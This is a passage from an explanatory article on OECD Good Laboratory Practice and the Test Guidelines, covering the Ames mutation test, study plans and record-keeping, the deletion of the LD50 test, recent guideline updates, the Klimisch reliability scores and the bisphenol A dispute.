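| How to do routine tasks | GLP | Written procedures that management has approved |
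| How to record and correct a count | GLP | Prompt, dated entries; corrections leave the old figure visible |
| How to depart from the plan | GLP | A signed amendment or a documented deviation |
| Who checks the work | GLP | Quality assurance staff who take no part in the study |
| What to keep afterwards | GLP | Plan, raw data, report and supporting records |

### What Test Guideline 471 settles

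The bacteria in an Ames test carry a mutation that prevents them from making an amino acid they need. The laboratory puts them on plates that contain only a trace of it, enough for a few cell divisions. Most then stop growing, but a few regain the ability to make the amino acid through a second mutation that reverses the first, and these grow into visible colonies. This happens at a low rate by chance. If the test substance causes mutations, more colonies appear.

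Different chemicals damage DNA in different ways, so one strain is not enough. The OECD's *Bacterial Reverse Mutation Test* (2020), the current text of Test Guideline 471, recommends five. Four are strains of *Salmonella typhimurium*: TA1535, TA98, TA100, and one of TA1537, TA97 or TA97a. DNA has two kinds of base pair, GC and AT, and in these four strains the main site for the reversing mutation has GC pairs, so they may miss certain oxidising chemicals, hydrazines, and chemicals that link the two DNA strands together. The fifth strain has an AT pair at that site and can be *Salmonella* TA102 or one of two versions of *Escherichia coli* WP2 uvrA.

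The test may not need five strains. Experts at a 2017 workshop concluded that fewer would detect most mutagens (Schoeny, Cross and colleagues, 2020). The guideline still requires five. Its 2020 edition corrected only the registry numbers of some control chemicals, and Delrue (2025), in *Updates on Test Guidelines for Genotoxicity Assessment Assays*, listed no project to revise it.

For a substance that dissolves and does not poison the bacteria, the recommended top dose is 5 milligrams per plate. Each lower dose is roughly a third of the one above, so the series would be about 5, 1.6, 0.5, 0.16 and 0.05 milligrams. If the substance is toxic below 5 milligrams, the laboratory tests up to a toxic dose. It also needs enough lower doses, because dead bacteria form no colonies, so a badly chosen range could miss a mutagen.

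Some chemicals become mutagenic only after an animal's body has altered them. Bacteria lack the enzymes that do this, so the laboratory runs the test a second time with S9, an extract of rodent liver that usually makes up 5 to 30 percent of the activation mixture. Testing five strains at five doses, with three plates per dose, both with and without S9, requires 150 plates. If the laboratory also makes three plates for each negative and positive control, for every strain with and without S9, the total is 210.

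For each plate, the laboratory mixes 0.1 millilitres of culture, containing about 100 million bacteria, into 2 millilitres of soft agar, along with the test solution and either S9 mixture or a buffer. The laboratory can instead leave the bacteria with the substance for 20 minutes or more before adding the agar, which works better for some chemicals, including aldehydes. The plates stay at 37°C for 48 to 72 hours, and then someone counts the colonies.

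The negative control plates contain the solvent without the test substance. The positive controls contain known mutagens, such as sodium azide for strains TA1535 and TA100. They serve the same purpose as the mice that Chemagro wanted IBT to feed a carcinogen. If the positive controls show no increase, the test was not working and a negative result is worthless. Under the guideline, laboratories should not use one of the listed controls, 2-aminoanthracene, as the only evidence that the liver extract is active.

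Suppose TA100 plates with solvent alone average 120 colonies, and the averages at five rising doses are 118, 131, 165, 240 and 390. This is a positive result because the count rises with the dose. If every average were close to 120 except one of 165 at the middle dose, the laboratory would have to repeat the experiment to see whether the increase recurred. A reproducible increase at a single dose in a single strain, with or without S9, can be enough for a positive result.

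The test guideline sets no numerical threshold for a positive result, such as a doubling of the count. Laboratories must consider biological relevance first and may use statistics as an aid, but statistical significance cannot be the only reason for calling a result positive. They need not repeat a clear positive, but they should follow an ambiguous result with further testing, preferably under changed conditions. If they decide not to confirm a negative result, they must justify the decision.

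A negative result means only that the substance did not cause mutations in these bacteria under these conditions. Some carcinogens work by other mechanisms, and the test is poorly suited to some substances, such as antibiotics that kill the bacteria. Test Guideline 471 states that the test gives no direct information on how potent a substance is in mammals.

### From the signed plan to the archive

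Suppose a company wants to know whether a new pesticide ingredient causes mutations, and needs a study that regulators abroad will accept. It starts by finding a laboratory that has been inspected for this kind of work. Germany's register, BfR's *Verzeichnis GLP Prüfeinrichtungen / Prüfstandorte* (2026), lists each laboratory's areas of expertise by number. The entry for BSL Bioservice in Planegg, for example, includes 3, the number for mutagenicity.

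Before the study begins, the laboratory's management appoints a Study Director. Management also keeps a master schedule, which lists all the studies at the site. The schedule helps management plan staff time and makes it harder to hide a study with unwelcome results. If the laboratory stops a study early, the OECD expects it to explain why in an amendment to the study plan and to update the master schedule.

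The company sends the substance with its batch number and purity, and the company and the laboratory must agree on a way to verify its identity. The Study Director then writes the study plan. Under the OECD Principles, the plan must state the purpose of the study, identify the substance, name the people and sites involved, and give the proposed start and end dates of the experiment. Where applicable, it must also explain the choice of test system (here, the bacteria) and set out the doses, measurements and any statistical methods.

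GLP therefore requires the Study Director to write down how many doses the laboratory will test, but it sets no minimum. A plan with two doses could comply with GLP but would not meet Test Guideline 471. Quality assurance staff check that the plan contains everything GLP requires. For short studies that use routine techniques, such as the Ames test, a laboratory can keep a general plan on file and add a supplement for each new substance.

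The study formally begins on the day the Study Director signs the plan. From then on, GLP calls an intended change to the plan an amendment and an unintended departure from it a deviation. Suppose the first plates show that the substance is toxic at 0.5 milligrams, and the Study Director decides to add some lower doses. The Study Director must justify this amendment, sign and date it, and keep it with the plan. If the incubator drops to 33°C overnight, staff describe and explain the deviation, the Study Director assesses how it affected the study, and the account stays with the raw data.

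The distinction is useful because someone could make an intended change to steer the study towards a convenient answer, so a named person has to defend it. Nobody can approve an accident in advance, so the laboratory can only report it honestly afterwards. Both sets of rules can apply to the same accident, such as a technician dropping one of three plates. Under Test Guideline 471, losing the occasional plate does not necessarily invalidate the test, but under GLP the laboratory must still record that the third count is missing and why.

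Much of the daily work appears in neither the guideline nor the study plan. Test Guideline 471 calls for "established procedures" to prepare, check and store stocks of bacteria, and lists the traits to check, but it is not a bench manual. Under GLP, standard operating procedures cover this work. They are written instructions for activities "normally not specified in detail in study plans or test guidelines". In an Ames laboratory they would cover tasks such as labelling plates, calibrating the incubator and cleaning the colony counter. Management approves them, staff must have the current version to hand, and the laboratory keeps old versions so that an auditor can see which instructions applied on a given day.

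When the plates come out of the incubator, whoever counts them must record each figure directly, promptly and legibly, then initial and date it. If the technician writes 132 and then realises that the count was 123, the first number must stay readable beside the correction, with a reason, a date and initials. Computer systems must keep the same history automatically. These rules let somebody else find out, months later, who counted and what they changed, but they don't make the count more accurate.

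Quality assurance staff can inspect a particular study, the whole facility, or a process that the laboratory repeats in many studies. Inspecting the process suits the Ames test, which may be too short to make inspecting each study practical. Quality assurance staff report in writing to management and the Study Director. Government inspectors can ask to see these reports to judge whether quality assurance is working, but the OECD says that inspectors must never use them as "an easy way to identify inadequacies". If they did, quality assurance staff would have a reason to write down less.

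After checking the final report, quality assurance staff sign a statement listing their inspections. The Study Director signs the report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data and states how far the study complied with GLP. This allows for studies that did not fully comply, as EPA's rules also do.

Both sets of rules require the report to identify the substance, describe the method and discuss the results. Test Guideline 471 also requires the count from every plate, the averages and standard deviations, and the laboratory's past control results, which let a reader tell whether 120 colonies on a solvent plate is normal for that laboratory. GLP also requires the dates, the names of those responsible, the quality assurance statement and the place where the laboratory stores the records.

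Once the Study Director has signed the report, any correction or addition needs a formal amendment with a reason and a new signature. In August 2026 the OECD clarified that the amendment should include both the original and the changed passage, and that quality assurance staff must inspect it. The laboratory should send it promptly to the sponsor, who passes it on to the regulators.

The study plan, raw data and final report then go into the archive, along with samples of the substance where GLP requires them. Only authorised staff may enter, and the archivist records whatever goes in or out. The archive also holds training records, equipment maintenance records and quality assurance inspection results, because an auditor who doubts a count may want to check whether the technician was trained to do it. National authorities set the retention period, and the OECD does not expect them to agree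 on one. If the laboratory closes and has no legal successor, its archive goes to the sponsors.

### Where the two rules meet

GLP mentions the test method in two places. Section 8.2.4 requires the study plan to refer to the "OECD Test Guideline or other test guideline or method" that the laboratory will use, and section 9.2.5 requires the same reference in the final report. The words "or other" make the conduct rules independent of the OECD's own methods. A laboratory could use its own method or FDA's *Bacterial Reverse Mutation Test*, which describes the same two basic procedures, and the conduct rules described above would apply unchanged.

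For example, several laboratories have developed miniature versions of the Ames test because the standard test, which uses plates 90 to 100 millimetres across, consumes more of the substance than a company may have early in development. A Study Director can run a miniature version under GLP by naming it in the study plan, and inspectors can audit the study like any other. But the OECD has reviewed these versions without making them a Test Guideline, and Delrue lists the OECD's review papers among the documents that the 1981 Decision does not cover. A company would therefore have to persuade each regulator that the method was good enough.

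Unless national rules require it, a laboratory does not have to follow GLP when it validates a method, which means showing that the method works. According to the OECD, the laboratory can even finish validation after the study starts, but it should have fully validated its methods before anyone treats the results as valid. It should also keep the validation data, since an auditor may need them to reconstruct the study.

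The laboratory is also responsible for the software it uses. Some Test Guidelines refer to free programs that do the calculations. The OECD offers these programs for download on its website but has neither validated nor approved them. A laboratory that uses one in a GLP study must have evidence that it works for the purpose, even if a Test Guideline refers to it. If the supplier has no documentation, the laboratory must do the full validation itself.

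The Principles are not entirely neutral between tests. Although they are about management, their section on test systems includes advice on animal husbandry, with rules about changing bedding, isolating sick animals and giving new arrivals time to settle in. These rules were evidently written with rats in mind, and none of them concerns a laboratory that only grows bacteria. They do no harm in an Ames study, because staff can ignore whatever does not apply.

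The two sets of rules overlap more awkwardly on the vehicle, the liquid that carries the test substance. Section 6.2.5 of GLP requires the laboratory to determine how much of the substance is in the vehicle (concentration), whether it is evenly mixed (homogeneity) and whether it lasts (stability). Test Guideline 471 is less strict. The report must give the substance's stability in the solvent only "if known", and the laboratory can avoid the question of storage by making a fresh solution.

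Measuring the concentration of the liquid can show that the bacteria received a lower dose than intended. To put a top dose of 5 milligrams on a plate in 0.1 millilitres of solution, the laboratory needs 50 milligrams per millilitre. If the powder settles at the bottom of the flask and the liquid that reaches the plates contains only 20 milligrams per millilitre, the actual top dose is 2 milligrams. Even with perfect records and correct colony counts, the report would then describe a negative result at 5 milligrams, a dose the bacteria never received.

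The OECD addressed which rule should prevail in October 2022, evidently because laboratories had asked. It acknowledged that some Test Guidelines do not require these measurements, but said that a study claiming to comply with GLP needs them anyway. Field trials have some latitude, because farm chemicals are mixed into a tank of water just before spraying and collecting samples for analysis is often impractical. Laboratory studies do not. If a laboratory leaves out the measurements, the Study Director must report a deviation from GLP and assess whether it undermines the study, even if the laboratory fully followed Test Guideline 471.

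This requirement is hard to classify as a rule for the test or a rule for its conduct. Measuring a concentration is laboratory science and adds equipment and cost to the experiment, so it looks like part of the method. But the reason for measuring it applies to every test in which a substance goes into a liquid, which is a good argument for stating the requirement once in GLP instead of repeating it in dozens of guidelines. The drawback is that a laboratory cannot design a GLP study from the Test Guideline alone.

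## From 1998 to 2026: test methods change often, conduct rules rarely

The same GLP requirements apply to every kind of test, so the OECD can add or replace a test method without revising them. The OECD's list of changes to the Test Guidelines, printed with the 1981 Decision, has 32 amendments between May 1983 and September 2019. The Council has revised the text of GLP once, in 1997.

| Period | Amendments | New guidelines | Updated guidelines | Deleted guidelines |
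|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1989 | 6 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| 1992–1998 | 6 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| 2000–2009 | 11 | 52 | 25 | 1 |
| 2010–2019 | 9 | 34 | 50 | 8 |
| Total | 32 | 128 | 106 | 9 |

In the 1980s the OECD mostly added new guidelines to fill gaps in the collection. By the 2010s it was updating old guidelines more often than it added new ones, and it had begun to delete some.

Individual test methods are more stable than the comparison of 32 amendments with one revision suggests. The collection has more than 160 guidelines, so 106 updates in 36 years average less than one per guideline. Test Guideline 471, the bacterial test for mutations, dates from the same year as the current text of GLP and has hardly changed since. But in most years at least one method needs updating. If methods and conduct rules shared a single text, governments would have had to reopen it each time.

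The two sets of rules now also change by different procedures. On 9 April 2018 the Council authorised a committee of chemicals officials, then called the Joint Meeting and now the Chemicals and Biotechnology Committee, to amend the annex that contains the Test Guidelines, citing their "purely technical nature". The authorisation does not cover the annex on GLP, so the Council must still approve changes to that text itself. That description fits most amendments to the Test Guidelines, but deleting Test Guideline 401, the classic lethal-dose test, was also an ethical decision.

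### From proposal to Test Guideline

A new guideline normally starts with a proposal from a member country. Every year, the countries' national coordinators for the Test Guidelines decide which proposals to put on the OECD's work plan. Outside groups can join in. In 2026 the coordinators accepted a project from the United States and members of the International Council on Animal Protection in OECD Programmes (ICAPO), a coalition of animal protection groups. The project is to develop a test that uses reconstructed human airway tissue to identify chemicals that irritate the respiratory tract. According to ICAPO (2026), projects typically stay on the work plan for one to three years.

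Before countries agree to rely on a test method, they want evidence that it is reliable and measures what it is meant to measure. The OECD began work on its advice for gathering this evidence, a process called validation, in 1998 and published it in 2005 as Guidance Document 34, the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance*. The method's developers first write a protocol detailed enough for other laboratories to follow. Several laboratories then use it to test the same reference chemicals, whose effects are known from earlier tests. The chemicals usually carry code numbers so that the staff don't know what result to expect.

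Suppose three laboratories test 50 reference chemicals, of which 30 irritate the eye and 20 do not. If all three reach the same verdict on 45 of the 50, their agreement, a measure of reliability, is 90 percent. If the method identifies 27 of the 30 irritants, its detection rate is also 90 percent. If it wrongly flags 4 of the 20 non-irritants, its false alarm rate is 20 percent. The OECD needs both comparisons because laboratories can agree perfectly and still all be wrong. The acceptable error rates depend on the method's purpose. A method used to clear chemicals as harmless must miss very few irritants, but it can have more false alarms if another test will follow.

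Experts then draft the guideline, the OECD circulates the draft for comment, and the national coordinators approve it. Once the committee adopts it, the 1981 duty of acceptance covers the new method.

Validation of this kind works best when the new method is used to answer the same question as an old one. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) explains that this is often impossible for complex hazards, such as harm to reproduction, because tests on cells produce different information from tests on animals. No single animal result can then serve as the right answer, so regulators have to decide whether several cell tests and computer models together give enough protection. A workshop report for the national coordinators, published by the OECD, also concluded that new technologies may need new procedures for validation,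 technical review and standardisation.

The coordinators have agreed to revise Guidance Document 34. The European Commission is leading the revision with the United States and the Netherlands, and expects to finish by the end of 2027. Kovatch (2024), *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34*, the US national coordinator's report on the project, mentions a long process of review and approval. According to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a conference announcement by ESTIV, a European society for in vitro toxicology, the revision will include clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation and more advice on training laboratories to use it. Better criteria may not speed things up much if nobody pays for the laboratory work, and the Commission's consultations identified a shortage of money for validation studies as an obstacle.

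### How the OECD deleted the lethal-dose test

The Council adopted Test Guideline 401 in May 1981 as part of the first set of guidelines. It described the standard test for acute oral toxicity, the harm from swallowing a substance once or over a short period. A laboratory gave different doses to groups of animals, usually rats, and counted the deaths to estimate the LD50, the dose that kills half of them. Regulators use LD50 ranges to classify and label chemicals. OECD (2001) called the test "the most heavily criticised test in terms of animal welfare".

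The OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines* (2001), which asked the Council to delete the test, called the original version scientifically sound. But its designers had never seriously considered how to avoid unnecessary suffering. In 1987 the OECD cut the number of animals from 30 to 20, but criticism kept growing. By 1998 the OECD had adopted three alternatives.

| Test Guideline | History | Method | Animals per test |
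|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | Adopted 1981, deleted 2002 | Give several groups different doses and count the deaths | 30, then 20 from 1987 |
| 420, fixed dose | Adopted 1992, revised 2001 | Give set doses and look for clear signs of poisoning | 5 to 9 |
| 423, acute toxic class | Adopted 1996, revised 2001 | Dose three animals at a time; the deaths determine the next step | 5 to 9 |
| 425, up-and-down | Adopted 1998, revised 2001 | Dose one animal at a time, raising the dose after a survival and lowering it after a death | Usually fewer than 10, at most 15 |

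The figures for Test Guidelines 420 and 423 come from *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity*, a comparison by the Canadian Council on Animal Care (CCAC). It gives 25 animals for the old test where the OECD gives 20, perhaps because the CCAC figure includes animals used to find a suitable dose range. By either count, the new tests typically use less than half as many animals.

The up-and-down procedure saves animals by choosing each dose based on the last result. If a rat survives 175 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the next receives 550. If that one dies, the dose goes back to 175. The doses soon cluster around the level that kills about half the animals, so the laboratory uses few animals on doses that nearly all or nearly none would survive. The idea was more than a decade old by 1998. According to the OECD guideline, *Acute Oral Toxicity: Up-and-Down Procedure* (2001), Bruce proposed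 using it for chemicals in 1985, and the standards body ASTM adopted a version in 1987.

Laboratories could validate these methods against the test they were meant to replace, because decades of lethal animal testing had left a large set of reference results. OECD Test Guideline 423 reports extensive validation against LD50 values from the published literature.

Replacing the old test still took several years. In June 1999 the Joint Meeting agreed in principle to drop Test Guideline 401 once experts had revised the three alternatives and written guidance on choosing among them. It had also ordered a questionnaire on why regulators needed acute toxicity data, since a replacement had to meet their requirements. In February 2000 it extended the deadlines because of questions about testing mixtures and about the law. Experts reached full consensus in Paris that August. Nine member countries and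 industry then commented on the drafts, and the national coordinators approved revised versions in March 2001.

The Joint Meeting endorsed the package in June 2001. In the United States, a peer review panel examined the revised Test Guideline 425, and the OECD made small corrections to its statistics. *Overview and Recommendations*, by ICCVAM, the US interagency committee on alternative test methods, recommended the revised Test Guideline 425 in place of the conventional LD50 test. The OECD's environment committee agreed in October, and the Council adopted the three revised guidelines on 17 December 2001. The last stage took 16 months, even though the experts were in full agreement.

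The same decision deleted Test Guideline 401, but with a year's delay so that laboratories and governments could learn the new methods. The deletion took effect on 17 December 2002, according to the OECD's *Test No. 401* page. Companies sometimes submit a study years after the laboratory work, so governments must still accept one done under the old guideline if the company can show that it began before the deletion. They may refuse a study that began later, and the company may then have to repeat it by one of the new methods.

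GLP helps a company prove whether its study began before the deadline, because the date on the signed study plan sets the study's start date. The Council did not specify what proof it wanted, but an archived plan that an inspector can check against the master schedule is an obvious candidate.

The deletion required no change to GLP. A laboratory that moved from Test Guideline 401 to 425 had to retrain staff and rewrite its study plans and some of its working instructions. The Study Director's duties, the quality assurance checks and the archive rules stayed the same. Under the new method, the laboratory cannot know in advance how many animals it will use, but the study plan can state the rules for choosing the next dose and stopping the test, along with a maximum number of animals.

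New methods do not always change what regulators ask for. Since 1992, Test Guideline 420 has let laboratories look for signs of poisoning instead of deaths. In June 2026 the European Commission still listed this switch as a short-term action for acute toxicity studies, alongside wider use of computer models to predict acute oral toxicity.

### The updates of 2025 and 2026

The OECD announced 56 updates on 25 June 2025, according to *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025), an account by ICAPO's secretariat. Some widened the use of an existing method. For example, Test Guideline 467, which combines several sources of information to assess eye damage, now covers surfactants, the active ingredients in detergents. Others dealt with practical problems. The OECD removed EpiSkin, a commercial model of human skin, from two skin test guidelines because manufacturers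 no longer sold it.

Seven guidelines for tests on fish and rodents now let laboratories collect tissue for "omics" analysis, which measures thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once. Toxicologists hope these measurements will reveal how a chemical causes harm and eventually allow shorter studies. Slankster-Schmierer doubts that the change will reduce animal use, at least for now. Collecting the tissue gives laboratories more samples to label, store and trace, but GLP already has general rules for handling and archiving specimens.

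*OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) describes more new methods, which the OECD published in July 2026. One is ToxTracker, a cell test for damage to genetic material, so a company testing for this damage now has another recognised method besides the bacterial test. Another uses human liver cells to test whether a chemical increases the production of three enzymes that break down foreign substances. A third detects chemicals that activate or block the human receptor for glucocorticoids, a group of hormones that includes cortisol.

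The OECD also added two methods to Test Guideline 442D, which covers skin allergy. One of them, α-Sens, does not use fetal bovine serum, a cell-culture ingredient from the blood of unborn calves. The guideline now contains several methods for the same stage of an allergic reaction, and a laboratory can choose among them without changing its rules on signatures or archives.

### How independent the conduct rules are

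The text of GLP has survived all this partly because it is general. It defines a test system as any biological, chemical or physical system used in a study, or a combination of these, which covers a dish of liver cells as well as a rat. The OECD has published a numbered series of documents to tell laboratories what the general wording requires in practice. Three of these deal with changes in how laboratories work.

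Advisory document No. 14, from 2004, applies GLP to in vitro studies, which use cells, tissues or microorganisms outside a living animal. The Principles require a laboratory to record where a test system came from, when it arrived and in what condition. For a rat, these records might cover the breeder, the delivery date and a health check. A laboratory using a cell line needs to know the line's origin, how many times staff have divided and regrown it, and whether it is contaminated.

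No. 17, from 2016, covers computerised systems, and the OECD later added a supplement on cloud computing. Restricting access to an archive is harder when the records are on another company's servers. No. 22, from 2021, gives more detail on data integrity, meaning whether records are complete, accurate and protected against undetected changes.

Schumacher's *GLP: New Data Integrity Guideline*, a review for laboratory professionals, explains some of the requirements in No. 22. The audit trail, the computer's automatic history of changes, must be impossible to switch off or must show that someone has switched it off. Laboratories must number blank forms and control who receives them, so that nobody can discard a completed form and fill in a clean one unnoticed. The document also distinguishes static data, such as a printout, from dynamic data, such as an electronic file that a reader can reprocess.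 An auditor who sees only the printout of a colony count cannot check how the software separated two touching colonies.

Schumacher praises the document but finds its section on data governance very short. He is also surprised that it allows email in GLP work without discussing how hard email systems are to validate. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, a Swiss working group was still discussing at the end of 2025 whether laboratories needed more guidance on retaining emails.

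The conduct rules have therefore changed more than their single revision suggests. The Council has not revised the Principles since 1997, but the OECD has put much of the new detail into supporting documents, which are easier to issue. In April 2025 the OECD's GLP working group discussed new guidance on inspecting parts of studies done in other countries, and noted that existing documents on field studies, studies shared between sites and foreign inspections might need updating to match.

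Nos. 17 and 22 are weak evidence against the idea that conduct rules are independent of the test. The OECD needed new guidance because record-keeping technology changed, and that change affects every method. Electronic records need an audit trail whether they hold rat weights or bacterial colony counts. No. 14 is a stronger objection because the OECD wrote it for one broad class of tests. But it covers cell tests in general, so the OECD did not have to write separate conduct rules for ToxTracker or for each skin allergy method.

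The OECD's 2018 guidance on good in vitro method practices mixes method and conduct much more openly. Like GLP, it covers staff responsibilities, facilities, written procedures and record storage. It also covers cell quality and how to judge whether a method performs well enough, which are questions of test design. The combination is practical because a laboratory setting up a cell test has to deal with all of these together. For instance, some cell lines respond differently after staff have regrown them many times, so the method needs a limit on regrowth, set by someone who knows the cells. Recording how many times staff have regrown each batch is a matter of conduct, and without that record nobody can tell whether the laboratory kept to the limit.

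The same guidance compares GLP with ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, and explains that the two have different purposes. ISO/IEC 17025 focuses on how a laboratory operates and whether it can produce consistent, scientifically valid results. Outside accreditors check whether a laboratory can properly perform particular test methods. GLP focuses on the conduct of each study. A laboratory can be skilled at a test method but keep poor records of a study, or the reverse.

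Technical competence therefore doesn't fit neatly under either method or conduct. GLP requires trained staff and records of their training, but it cannot define skill at a particular cell test. The OECD covers some of that in the Test Guidelines, by listing proficiency chemicals that a laboratory can test to show it gets the expected results. These lists must be updated like any other part of a method. In June 2025 the OECD updated the one in Test Guideline 456, a test of hormone production in human cells, because in 2022 it had agreed on a new way to interpret the data.

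### The EU's evaluation of its GLP directives

The EU has recently asked whether its own conduct rules still work. Directive 2004/10/EC requires laboratories to apply the Principles of GLP, and Directive 2004/9/EC covers inspection. Many other laws depend on these directives, and the European Commission's *EU Legislation with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Provisions* (2024) collects the relevant provisions. A change to the directives could therefore affect laboratories that test medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals.

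The Commission opened a public consultation on 14 March 2025 and took evidence until 6 June. Freyr Solutions' *EU Launches Evaluation of Good Laboratory Practice Directives* (2025), a regulatory consultancy's notice, reports that the evaluation covers the directives' effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence and added value at EU level. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the directives still help to prevent fraud, support mutual acceptance of data, reduce animal testing and lower costs. The Swiss authorities called the project both an evaluation and an impact assessment, which suggests that the Commission was at least considering changes.

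The Commission planned to adopt the evaluation in the first quarter of 2026, and the EU Publications Office has a catalogue entry for it. But the Commission's June 2026 roadmap on animal testing reports no findings from the evaluation and proposes no change to the two directives. The roadmap sets out dozens of actions for validating and adopting new test methods, with deadlines as late as 2029.

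## From 1997 to 2026: disputes over studies that meet one set of rules and not the other

Because the Test Guidelines and GLP are separate rules, a study can meet both, only one, or neither. Governments have promised each other to accept studies that meet both. Each government decides for itself how to treat the rest, and toxicologists have argued for decades about how it should.

### The four cases

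| The study followed | Example | Must other countries accept it? | What a regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Test Guideline and GLP | A water flea test from an inspected laboratory | Yes | Interpret it freely, but not demand a repeat |
| A Test Guideline only | A bacterial mutation test from a university laboratory that no GLP inspector visits | No | Use it if the records are good enough |
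| GLP only | A miniature bacterial mutation test with a full archive | No | Use it if the method is good enough |
| Neither | A journal article on a new way to measure hormone effects | No | Weigh it alongside other evidence |

Under the OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019), regulators do not have to accept a GLP study that uses a non-OECD method, however good its records are. They can still use the study but have to judge the method for themselves.

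Laboratories sometimes claim to have worked "in the spirit of GLP". The OECD advises regulators to treat this wording as a reason for doubt. A laboratory with a clean inspection record can produce a study outside GLP if the Study Director does not claim compliance for it.

The OECD (2015) explained in a set of questions and answers that nobody has to accept a study from a country outside the agreement, even if inspectors from a member country have visited the laboratory.

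Governments can still use any study they consider scientifically valid. The OECD gives as examples studies that predate the guideline for their type of test and studies that use methods too new to have one. Regulators can also ask for further tests when a study meets both sets of rules but gives them too little information or conflicts with other results.

REACH is stricter about new toxicity tests than about old ones. Under Annex XI, a company can submit existing data from a study that followed neither a recognised method nor GLP, if the study covered the key measurements, lasted long enough and was adequately documented. Repeating an old animal study only to improve its documentation would kill more animals and might add no information.

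### Who judges the science

In a position paper, the OECD (2016) made the regulatory reviewer responsible for judging a study's design and conclusions. It explained that GLP focuses on administering and managing the study, "rather than the science of the study being undertaken". The reviewer still depends on GLP, because evaluating an experiment properly requires reliable data and enough records to reconstruct what happened. The OECD's advice that laboratories can validate a method outside GLP fits this division, since validation concerns the science.

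The OECD's 2019 guidance for regulators is less careful. It concludes that GLP compliance provides assurance of the quality of the data and "the validity of the results", which a reader could easily take to mean that a GLP study has measured the right thing. The same guidance warns that results out of line with other scientific sources may raise concern about a study's GLP status. Such results are a sensible reason to order an audit, because someone may have invented them, but a correct and surprising discovery would also be out of line with other sources.

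### The Klimisch scores

A regulator may receive hundreds of studies on one chemical and needs a way to sort them. *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating the Quality of Experimental Toxicological and Ecotoxicological Data* (Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, 1997) proposed four categories: reliable without restriction, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable. It became the established scheme in EU chemicals regulation, according to *Evaluating reliability and risk of bias of in vivo animal data*, a later paper on a rival tool.

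A European food safety opinion, *Scientific opinion on the renewal of the authorisation of proFagus Smoke R714*, reproduces the definitions. The top category is for studies that follow accepted testing guidelines, "preferably performed according to GLP", or that closely resemble a guideline study. The next category, scored 2, is for studies that depart somewhat from the guideline and mostly did not follow GLP. Because one score covers both method and conduct, a reader who sees a 2 cannot tell whether the laboratory changed the experiment or kept looser records.

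Suppose a laboratory tests a hormone-like chemical on a strain of rat that barely responds to hormones. The study follows the test guideline and GLP, finds no effect and scores 1 for reliability. A university laboratory then uses a more responsive strain and a new measurement, without GLP, and finds an effect, but its study scores 2 at best. The study that was less likely to detect the effect gets the better score. Klimisch and colleagues defined relevance separately from reliability, so a careful reviewer could raise the choice of strain under relevance, but a reviewer in a hurry could look only at the score.

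This is why scientists who study hormones have been among the scheme's main critics. *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)* contrasts the Klimisch criteria with those that endocrinologists propose, which include suitable controls, sensitive animals and appropriate measurements. *A proposed framework for the systematic review and integrated assessment (SYRINA)* adds that there is no evidence that GLP studies have a lower risk of bias. Bias here means systematic error, which can arise when, for example, the person examining the animals knows which ones received the chemical. Staff can follow GLP's rules for recording, signing and archiving an observation even if the observation is biased.

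A study's reliability rating depends heavily on the scoring method. Kase and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)*, had assessors rate eight studies with the Klimisch method and with the more detailed CRED method. The assessors called a study reliable, with or without restrictions, in 53 percent of the Klimisch evaluations and 26 percent of the CRED ones. The ratings differed significantly for three of the eight studies, most of all for an industry report, which was rated less reliable under CRED. The result suggests that the simpler Klimisch method lets assessors overlook faults, although eight studies are a small sample and stricter scores are not necessarily more accurate.

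### The bisphenol A dispute

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy resins that line food cans. Small amounts get into food, and BPA weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. By 2008 university and government scientists had published hundreds of studies reporting harm in animals at low doses. FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) nevertheless considered BPA safe at the levels people were consuming. They relied mainly on two large studies that followed GLP. Rochelle Tyl had directed both at RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina, with money from the chemical industry.

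Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, argued that the agencies had mistaken GLP for a sign of good science. They pointed out that GLP sets no standard for the quality of a study's design, the sensitivity of its measurements or how up to date its methods are. They objected to regulators treating industry's GLP studies as better than publicly funded ones, though they did not want to abolish GLP for industry. The publicly funded studies had passed peer review both when the scientists applied for funding and before publication, and other laboratories had sometimes replicated them.

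Myers and colleagues' best examples are studies of animals that could not have shown the effect. Tyl's rat study used a strain that, they say, responds to a potent synthetic oestrogen only at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day or more, whereas women taking oral contraceptives get about 0.3 micrograms per kilogram a day. In two other industry-funded GLP studies, the positive control, a known oestrogen, had no effect, and a government panel rejected both studies for that reason. Tyl replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that vom Saal had recommended the control dose used in those two studies, and that nobody had replicated his finding that it worked.

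The main argument was over Tyl's second study, in mice, which followed OECD Test Guideline 416 as well as GLP. Tyl tested six BPA doses, from 0.003 to 600 milligrams per kilogram a day, with 28 mice of each sex per group in each generation. She also included two untreated groups and a positive control group that received estradiol, the main natural oestrogen. She found no effect of BPA on reproduction or development at 50 milligrams or below, and no harm of any kind at 5 milligrams or below.

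| Disputed point | Critics' explanation | Tyl's reply | Which decision it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The positive control used a high dose of estradiol | The mice or their feed made the test insensitive | Oestrogen in food takes a higher dose than other routes | How to design the test |
| Untreated mice had heavy prostates | Technicians may have weighed other tissue too | Examination of the tissue showed nothing extra | How to run the test, and technical skill |
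| Tyl gave conflicting ages for the same mice | The record-keeping was unreliable | Early figures were approximate; the range was 16 to 19 weeks | How to record the study |
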